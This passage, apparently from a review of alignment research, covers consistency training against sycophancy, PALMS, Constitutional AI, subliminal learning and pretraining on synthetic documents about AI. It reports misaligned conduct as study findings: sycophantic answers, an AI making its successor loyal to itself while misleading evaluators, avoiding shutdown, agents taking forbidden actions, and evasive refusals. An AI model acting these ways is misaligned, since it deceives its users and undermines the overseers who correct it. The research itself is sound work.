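Wei's method needs claims with known answers. Chua and colleagues removed this requirement with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains a model to answer a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a multiple-choice question and saved its reply. They then added a remark to the question, such as that the user thinks the answer is B, and fine-tuned the model to give the saved reply to the altered question. The two questions form a matched pair, and the model's own reply serves as the label.

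The cue pointed to a random option, which was sometimes the right one, so that it would carry no information about the answer rather than point away from it. The researchers used 64 paraphrases of the remark, placed it in different parts of the prompt, and sometimes had the user reject an answer instead of suggesting one. Half of the 10,000 examples included step-by-step reasoning. Another 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions, with replies from the same model, helped preserve its general abilities.

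For most cues, Chua's group measured the effect as follows:

biased reasoning rate = share choosing a given wrong answer with the cue − share choosing it without the cue

Before BCT, GPT-3.5 chose the suggested wrong answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% without a suggestion, a difference of 23 points. After BCT, it chose that answer 15.6% of the time, about 3 points above the same 12.5% baseline. The test questions came from datasets not used in training.

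They also tested eight other cues that were not in the training data. For "Are you sure?", the table shows the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. For option order, it shows how often reversing the options changed the model's choice. The control model had the same kind of extra training on its own replies, but without any cues.

| Cue | Untreated | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
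| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model has to explain a wrong answer placed in its reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square marks the answer in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcome of a bet suggests whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 |
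| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average without the trained cue | 43 | 38 | 27 |

On the untrained cues, the average fell by 16 points, or 37%. The control fell by 5 points, so some of the improvement came from further training on the model's own replies. Variety in the training cue mattered a great deal, since the reduction on untrained cues was only 20% when training used a single wording.

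BCT barely helped when the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer. Chua's group suggest that the model copied the faulty steps, whereas most of the other cues only draw it towards an option. The order of the options adds no text that a model could learn to ignore. BCT also didn't make answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question. The model had evidently learned to resist various misleading cues, but not to ignore irrelevant wording in general.

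In 1,040 replies that went along with a cue, the models' step-by-step reasoning hardly ever mentioned it. On questions from the MMLU knowledge test, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's replies gave a coherent argument for the wrong answer that the cue favoured. BCT reduced this to 15.1%. Someone judging replies by their reasoning might have approved many of these coherent but wrong arguments, which is a good reason to prefer a method that needs no such judgement.

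Accuracy on questions without cues fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control fell to 61.1%. The drop was clearer on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Copying out a misspelt quotation as instructed is not sycophantic, and BCT seems to have made GPT-3.5 somewhat worse at this kind of task.

### Consistency training in newer models

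Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to four of Google's Gemma models and to its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared BCT with three alternatives, including fine-tuning each model on the replies that Chua's group had saved from GPT-3.5, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trained a model to prefer the reply it gave without the cue over the one it gave with the cue.

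The third, activation consistency training (ACT), works on a model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt. The model learns to process the question with the cue as it originally processed the question without it:

loss = mean of ‖*h*(with cue) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(without cue)‖²

Here *h* stands for the activations of the model being trained and *h*<sub>0</sub> for those of the original model. The mean covers all layers and the text that the two versions share at the end of the prompt.

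The researchers had first tested the idea without training. They ran Gemma 2 2B on the question without the cue, then copied those activations into the model as it processed the question with the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% before. That is probably close to the maximum, because Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of ordinary MMLU questions wrong. If those errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will pick the suggested one 13% of the time by chance.

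The next table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU, in per cent:

| Model | Untreated | GPT-3.5's replies | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

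BCT and ACT did about equally well overall. BCT improved every model and changed accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions by at most two points. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5's replies instead lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. Synthetic replies from a weak model can evidently make a stronger one perform worse, and BCT avoids this by training each model on its own replies.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. It chose the user's wrong answer 14.0% of the time before BCT and 10.8% after. With the same allowance for chance errors as for Gemma, the cue accounted for about 11 points before BCT and 7 after. Wei's group noticed in preliminary tests in 2023 that ChatGPT and Bard were not very sycophantic, so commercial models may already have had some training against this form of sycophancy. The Gemini figures are for a May 2025 version with reasoning turned off. They come from short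 multiple-choice prompts, so they provide little evidence about flattery or about how the model responds when a user keeps arguing.

### Users who are right

A user's opinion can be good evidence. The professor in Wei's template has a doctorate in linguistics and comments on a claim about linguistics. Someone unsure of the answer would reasonably give his view some weight, but the training examples teach a model to give it none. This does no harm on the claims that passed the filter, since the model already answers those correctly, but it could do harm if the model also ignored the user's opinion on questions where the user is more likely to be right.

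BCT carries a more direct risk because it has no such filter. GPT-3.5 correctly answered only about 78% of the questions in the datasets Chua's group trained on, so the model learned to repeat some wrong answers, including some in reply to a user who had suggested the right one.

The main tests could not detect this kind of overcorrection. In Wei's sums the user was always wrong, so a model that always disagreed would have scored perfectly. The researchers considered adding true sums, but preliminary tests showed that the models, especially small ones, could not reliably recognise these as correct even without a user's opinion. In the tests by Chua's group, the suggested answers were always wrong and the "Are you sure?" test began only with correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have done best.

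Irpan and colleagues used only wrong suggestions in training as well. Their models could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposes, which would have looked like success on the test. Adding correct suggestions to the test would have shown whether they had.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) observes that earlier studies, including Wei's, mostly counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. It also counts how often a challenge leads a model to correct a mistake, and finds that the trade-off between the two depends on how much the model can write before it answers. Even a challenge that contains no new information can help a model find its own error if the model has room to reason.

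*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 questions in which a user offered a valid correction after a model answered wrongly. Llama 2 accepted 75.2% of the corrections when it simply reasoned step by step, but this also left it prone to accepting false ones. With the paper's method, which rewards good reasoning during training, it accepted 72.1% and was much less sycophantic. Training a model to resist false corrections therefore need not make it much less willing to accept valid ones, at least in this older model.

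*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. The model had first answered half of the questions incorrectly, and for these the user or the source gave the correct answer. Models that followed users more often also followed the source more often. A low sycophancy score may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to change an answer.

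Suppose a treatment reduces the share of wrong suggestions a model accepts from 40% to 10%, and the share of correct suggestions it accepts from 80% to 50%. Sycophancy has fallen by three quarters by the usual measure. But the gap between the two rates is still 40 percentage points, so the model may have become more stubborn without getting better at telling when the user is right. Wei, Chua, Irpan and their colleagues did not measure how often their treated models accepted correct suggestions, so their results cannot rule this out.

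## Written examples of stated values

Wei's group took the right answers for their training examples from existing datasets. No dataset has the right answer to a question like "What makes a person beautiful?", so a developer who wants a particular answer has to decide what it should be and supply examples. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) did this for GPT-3 with 80 questions and answers written by people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gave a model a short list of principles and had it write hundreds of thousands of examples. Both methods shifted models' answers in the intended direction. However, someone still has to choose the values, and a model that writes training data may also pass on traits that readers can't find in the text.

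### Eighty questions and answers

Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, began by choosing eight sensitive topics, such as health, relationships and terrorism, and writing down the position the model should take on each. On health, it should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment. On politics, it should stay nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake. On human characteristics, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

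The researchers then wrote questions, and a professional writer answered them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The researchers chose 70 because, in small trials with the largest model, basic qualities such as punctuation and answering the question stopped improving at about 60 examples.

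After fine-tuning and a first evaluation, the researchers added ten questions on topics where the model had done badly. One was the question about beauty. They outlined the answer, and the writer explained that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the model's output was poor. The researchers concluded that a model's answers will be about as well written as its examples.

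OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) gives the size of the finished dataset as about 120 kilobytes. GPT-3's original training data was nearly five million times larger. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight versions of GPT-3 on the dataset, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They also trained control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and encyclopedia articles, to test whether any well-written text would have the same effect.

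### Ratings, toxicity and model size

The test had 40 new questions, five on each topic, and every model answered each question three times. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen position, without knowing which model had written it. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

| Topic | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
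| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

The average over the eight topics rose from 2.88 to 3.92. Each rating in the table covers only 15 answers, so the smallest changes mean little. The largest gain came on a topic where some training questions closely resembled the test questions. But 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training data, so the model must have applied the positions beyond the questions it was trained on.

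The ratings measure agreement with a position, not the quality of advice. When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and cast doubt on oncologists, while the fine-tuned model advised seeing a doctor and listed the usual treatments. When a pupil described sexual abuse by a teacher, the fine-tuned model identified this as grooming and suggested telling someone, but it also told the pupil to be grateful for having a choice.

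Solaiman and Dennison also scored the models' outputs with a program that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Among the original models, toxicity tended to increase with size, and the largest model had the highest average score, but after fine-tuning it had the lowest. The control models scored between the original and fine-tuned models, so training on well-written text reduced toxicity a little, but the content of the examples mattered more.

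Human ratings also improved most in the largest models. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that developers will need fewer examples as models grow, because a larger model can draw on similar text from its pretraining. They did not test this by training models of each size on different numbers of examples.

The smaller models sometimes got worse after fine-tuning. The researchers had every model describe members of social groups and recorded the most characteristic word for each group. In the smallest model, the word for "Muslim" changed from "Brotherhood" to "Terrorism", and in the 760-million-parameter model from "Numberless" to "Isil". A single top word is a crude measure, but these changes suggest that training on a few good answers about sensitive topics may not weaken a model's stereotypes.

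Fine-tuning did little damage to other abilities. On 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge, no score for the largest model changed by more than 2.1 points.

### Critique and revision

Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces the hired writer with a model. The researchers started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a nonexistent app called VeryEasyHack.

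The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. It answers that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new reply advises strongly against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The training example pairs the user's question with this revised reply and leaves out the first reply and the critique, so a model trained on it learns to give the better answer straight away.

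Each pair of requests, one for a critique and one for a revision, expresses a principle. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them quite similar, and called the list a constitution. For each of 182,831 prompts, they ran four rounds of critique and revision, picking a principle at random each round, which produced more than 730,000 revisions. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on a mix of the revisions and ordinary helpful replies.

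The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, but the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In an example about shoplifting, the second critique called the revised reply perfect, and the fourth objected that the reply's talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the conversation suggested that the user was a child. Large models revised their replies almost as well without writing a critique first. The researchers kept the critiques because they make the reasons for a change easier to inspect.

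They scored successive revisions with models trained to predict human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, but helpfulness scores fell.

### Comparisons made by a model

The second phase adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, people's comparisons of replies train a reward model, here called a preference model, and the chatbot learns to write replies that this model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons about harm. It reads a conversation, two possible replies and a principle, such as to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. It then has to answer A or B, and the researchers turn the probabilities of the two answers into a label:

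label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

For example, if the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label for A is 0.75. These labels also teach the preference model how clear the choice was, and they worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave its answer a probability close to 1 every time. The researchers then limited its labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which made the trained chatbot's replies less extreme.

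The preference model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and from 135,296 in which people had chosen the more helpful reply. The method therefore used human labels for helpfulness but not for harm.

Crowdworkers compared the constitutional models with models trained on ordinary human feedback by talking with two models at once and choosing the better reply at each step. Models trained only on revisions were more harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. After the second phase, the constitutional models were less harmful than the human-label model at a similar level of helpfulness.

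The comparison somewhat favoured the constitutional models, as the researchers acknowledge. When Anthropic collected the human labels for training, it asked workers only to choose the less harmful reply, which probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, it told workers to prefer a reply that engages with the question if both were equally harmless, and the constitutional models were almost never evasive. The results show that a model can replace human labels for harm, but part of the advantage over human feedback may come from better instructions rather than from the source of the labels.

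Too much training in the second phase also led the models to scold users or end their replies with reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. With human labels, the same correction would have required collecting new comparisons.

### Whose values the examples express

Solaiman and Dennison based their positions mainly on US and international human rights law, which they describe as the perspective they felt able to represent. OpenAI adds Western social movements such as the US civil rights movement. Neither claims that the positions are universal. Solaiman and Dennison argue that no single organisation should decide how models behave everywhere, and that members of the communities affected should help to decide. They also recognise that one set of positions for a large population can marginalise minorities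 within it. But they write about injustice that "lack of a position is still a position", so avoiding the choice does not solve the problem.

OpenAI's approach at the time was to let its customers choose the values for their own applications, within the limits of its charter. This allows more variety, but it gives the choice to the company that builds a product, and the product's users may have no more say than before.

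Values enter through the people involved as well as through the written positions. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) points out that the engineers, dataset writers and output evaluators all bring their own. In the PALMS tests, 74% of the evaluators were white and none was over 54. The same commentary notes that so much human work makes the process slow and expensive, and therefore harder to repeat for many cultures.

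Constitutional AI is cheaper to repeat than collecting tens of thousands of labels, and its 16 principles are far easier to read and dispute. Its researchers chose the principles ad hoc and recommend that a wider group rework them. But when a principle refers to what a wise and ethical person would say, the model can only interpret "wise and ethical" using its earlier training, so some of the values come from that training rather than the list.

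Both methods can teach a model bad values as well as good ones. Solaiman and Dennison think GPT-3's pretraining text was broad enough to support nearly any position, and the Anthropic group warns that its method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

An article on Lawfare describes how the US government has used executive orders, procurement rules and other measures to influence the values that AI models express. It identifies the constitutions that laboratories now write, which are much longer than the 2022 list, as one place the government could intervene.

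### Do models follow their written principles?

Users learn little from a published principle if the model doesn't follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) proposes that, at a minimum, a model should satisfy its developer's own specification when judged by the developer's own models. GPT-4.1 writes test prompts for the statements in a specification, and judge models then mark whether each reply follows the relevant statement. The study tested 16 models from six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

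This standard is useful because a developer can hardly object to the rules or the judge. It is also lenient, since a judge from the same developer may misread a principle in the same way as the model it judges.

A forum post, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), reports on tests of 16 models acting as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Every scenario involved something that the developer's usage policy prohibits. All 16 took forbidden actions, from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine did so in most runs.

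These policies mainly restrict how customers use a model, so a violation does not prove that the model ignored principles it was trained on. The scenarios were also chosen to encourage violations. Still, the range from 2% to 79% shows that a published rule is a poor guide to whether a model will act on it. PALMS and Constitutional AI were tested in conversation, and good answers there are weak evidence of how a model will behave in longer tasks.

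### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Anyone can read 80 answers and judge what they teach, but nobody will read 730,000 revisions. Reading them might not be enough anyway, because Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated one of the main experiments.

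Researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They trained a control student on numbers the model produced without the instruction. When asked for their favourite animal, students whose teacher had been told it loved pandas named the panda more often than the control did.

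The effect was sometimes very large. When the preference was for a politician instead of an animal, one student based on Qwen 2.5 7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was also inconsistent, as students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect. Chess moves transmitted preferences too, though more weakly than numbers. The original experiments also transmitted misaligned behaviour, and used computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

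These lists never contained the word "panda", so filtering out that word would not change them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the panda lover's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a developer would first have to know which trait to look for.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that part of the signal was in how often each number occurred. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. These lists transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The signal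 evidently takes different forms in different models, which makes it harder to design one filter for all of them.

### The shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting as the same model. When two networks start with the same parameters, a training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, which affects its other behaviour. The researchers found no such transfer between models that started from different random parameters.

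Tang and colleagues tested this condition by varying what the two models had in common. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the median gain over the matching control in those runs only:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
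| Same initial numbers, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial numbers, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary for it. Even in the last four rows, such runs were more than three times as common as chance would plausibly produce. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

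The starting point mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs that shared a starting point had no consistent advantage. Developers often train small models on a larger model's probabilities, and using a teacher from another family then offers little protection against passing on a preference.

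In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it. They found that transfer was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the prompt, with one student model naming the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of replies when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training data, but in only 12.9% without them. However, Tang's group observed transfer when training all of a very small model, so LoRA cannot be the full explanation.

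These experiments matter for Constitutional AI because its first phase resembles them. A model that had been fine-tuned to be helpful wrote the revisions, and a pretrained model, presumably the one it came from, was trained on them. The most obvious risk is that the trained model would pick up the first model's willingness to help with harmful requests. The crowdworkers' tests would have revealed this, and the trained model was less harmful than the model that wrote the revisions, but the tests would not have revealed traits that nobody thought to test for.

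Written answers may also transmit more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, despite filtering. Developers who use generated examples therefore need to test the trained model as well as inspect the data, ideally comparing the model with a control trained on similar examples from a different generator. Testing matters more when each model writes training data for the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that, in such chains, traits that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

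## Synthetic documents about AI in pretraining

Generated documents describe how AI systems behave, whereas the written examples in the previous section show a model how to reply. A model that learns from these documents may come to behave as those systems do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models on corpora with different amounts and kinds of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the share of bad choices on a multiple-choice test from 45% to 9%. However, the documents described the same scenarios as many of the test questions. The evidence that text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly is much weaker.

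### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Pretraining text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Developers later tell the model trained on this text that it is an AI assistant. If the model has learned that AI systems lie and seek power, it may predict that this assistant will do the same, and users receive its predictions as replies. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users don't want, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

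The alternative view is that pretraining gives a model knowledge and skill but no settled character, and that developers then shape its conduct in posttraining with examples and rewards. Under both views, documents about AI in the pretraining data could affect the model before posttraining. The views differ on how much of that effect remains afterwards, so an experiment has to test the models both before and after posttraining.

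In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had already used human preferences in pretraining, without adding documents. A reward model scored the training text, and the language model learned to predict text given its score, so a developer could later ask it for high-scoring text. This method, called conditional training, reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares conditional training with four other pretraining methods and reports that it generally did best, with two exceptions. Filtering out bad text produced better code, and penalising the prediction of bad text protected better against attempts to provoke toxic replies.

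### Four corpora

Tice's group trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality documents. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test's format.

The researchers trained one model on the ordinary corpus and a second on a filtered corpus with almost no text about AI. For the other two, they added generated documents to the ordinary corpus, making up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in these documents behave badly in one model's corpus and well in the other's.

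The filter removed every document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models", and every document that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "deceives". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining data. They wanted to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI and accepted many false positives, such as a transcript that mostly advertises a free course in networking. The filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI.

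### From a test question to a document

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions from texts on AI safety. It based 2,671 questions on articles, essays and podcast transcripts, and 1,503 on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option is tempting because it would help an AI system pursue almost any goal, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

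One question comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which a system called Agent-4 tries to make its successor loyal to itself. The question tells the model that it is designing its own successor. It can make the successor adopt the developers' goals or the model's own. The researchers had other models write documents for both choices:

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Option in the test | Make the successor follow the official specification, even if the model's own preferences are lost | Make the successor loyal to the model's values, while evaluators believe that it follows the specification |
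| Generated document | A textbook chapter about an AI that chooses the official goals, with its reasons for not preserving its own values | A textbook chapter about an AI that preserves its own values and misleads the evaluators, with its reasons for not adopting the official goals |

The instructions for each document gave the situation, the action the AI took, the action it rejected and a format, such as a news article, a lecture or a film summary. The writer had to explain how the AI's preferences led to its decision, without repeating the options word for word. A typical document therefore also makes general claims about the AI, for example that it values openness with its supervisors.

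Each question from the articles has an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind. The whole collection has almost 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens. Generating about a billion tokens with OpenAI's and Google's cheaper batch services cost roughly $500, compared with about $35,000 to train each model.

In the test, a model reads a statement that it is an AI, followed by the situation and the two options, and answers with the letter of one option. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of each question, with different wording and both orders of the options.

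### Before and after posttraining

All four models then had the same posttraining, which was fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimisation on pairs of replies. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, as a percentage. In the tests after posttraining, the prompt began with "You are an AI assistant."

| Corpus | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
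|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after posttraining. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned option for 9.3% of the article questions, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary model.

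Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Doing both lowered the rate before posttraining to 4.2%, a small gain given the work of filtering a whole corpus. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model was trained on very little text about such decisions.

The documents about misaligned AI give the hypothesis much less support. They raised the rate by six points on the article questions and hardly at all on the textbook ones. After posttraining, the model trained on these documents was less misaligned than the ordinary one, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a model that has often read about bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier to suppress in posttraining.

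A model with no preference between two options would score 50%. The ordinary model scored close to that, at 45%, which hardly shows a preference for misaligned actions. Its answers also depended more on the order of the options than the other models' did, and averaging over both orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%. Ordinary text about AI may therefore have left it indecisive rather than misaligned.

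Each row in the table also represents a single pretrained model. Sellam's group found large differences between copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, so a change of six points could easily come from the seed alone. Chance is unlikely to explain the effect of the aligned documents, because Tice's group trained six models with them, varying the filter and the stage at which they added the documents, and none chose the misaligned option for more than 9.2% of the article questions before posttraining.

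### Could better posttraining do the same?

The safety examples in the posttraining data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test is about deception, power and resistance to control. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates any comparison between their method and ordinary posttraining. They think it may also explain why the model with aligned documents got slightly worse.

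They gave the same test to public models of similar size. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned option for 7.7% of the article questions and 3.7% of the textbook ones, compared with 9.3% and 7.1% for the model with aligned documents. A model can therefore score low without this group's documents. The OLMo models are more capable, which may have helped them, but the result is consistent with good posttraining being able to achieve much the same effect.

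The test is also easy for current systems. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time with that prompt, and 99% of the time when the researchers told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. The gap between the two rates confirms that the intended answers are clear, but a rate below 1% with the original prompt means the test can't distinguish between the best models.

### Adding the documents late

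Repeating pretraining is expensive, so Tice's group also tried adding the documents at the end. Some models saw them only in midtraining. Others went through an extra billion tokens afterwards, half of them synthetic. In both cases the documents came to about half a billion tokens, a tenth of the usual amount. These are the rates on the article questions, with the same prompts as in the previous table:

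| When added | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| In midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| After midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 | 73.5 | 47.5 |

Documents added late had a greater immediate effect, but posttraining undid more of it. Adding aligned documents after midtraining worked nearly as well in the end as adding them throughout. A developer could do this to an existing model, and the documents would cost about $250 at the price above.

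The results from misaligned documents added late in training are the best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. Only the models trained on these documents clearly favoured the misaligned option before posttraining, and only they remained worse than the ordinary model afterwards. But the remaining difference is about six points, and it came from documents that the researchers wrote for the test and placed where they would have the most influence, unlike ordinary text about AI.

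### The effect on other abilities

After posttraining, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. The model with aligned documents throughout averaged 45%, and the two with late documents averaged 47%.

Some individual benchmark results are less reassuring. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physics, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents appeared throughout training, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, adding the documents late in training lowered the score from 53% to 47%, although the paper describes MMLU as largely unchanged.

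The model trained on documents about misaligned AI had a similar loss on PIQA, scoring 54%, so learning to behave well probably did not cause the loss. The synthetic documents may have displaced more useful text, or the scores may vary by chance between runs, which the researchers could not afford to repeat.

### How far the textbook questions are held out

The researchers wrote documents only for the article questions, but the misaligned rate fell by 85% on the textbook questions and by 79% on the article ones. The model had clearly learned something more general than the answers to the article questions, since those alone would not have changed its score on the textbook questions.

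The trained model may have learned only that AI systems report to humans, rather than anything as broad as good character. That would be enough to do well on both sets of questions, which a single model wrote in the same format and about much the same dangers. In 14 of the 20 textbook questions printed in the paper, the aligned option is to report something to people or defer to their judgement, and AI systems do the same in many of the documents.

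An experiment with fiction also suggests that the effect is narrow. Tice's group replaced the documents with stories. Some were classics, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind AI companion written in, and others featured a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the main documents, and the researchers concede that the main reason may be that those documents resemble the test. They also suggest that most of the words in stories describe plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may be unable to apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions.

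Personality questionnaires gave similar results. Before posttraining, the aligned documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely affected broad traits such as extraversion. Posttraining then removed most of the differences between the models.

### Choosing a letter and acting

A model trained on thousands of accounts of what AI systems do in a situation can pick the matching option on a test without any tendency to act that way. This is a particular problem before posttraining, when the test is close to a question about what the documents contain. The test also presents two labelled options, whereas an agent in the middle of a long task has to recognise that it faces a choice. Tice and colleagues accept that they measured inclinations, not actions, because their models were too weak for long tasks or tool use.

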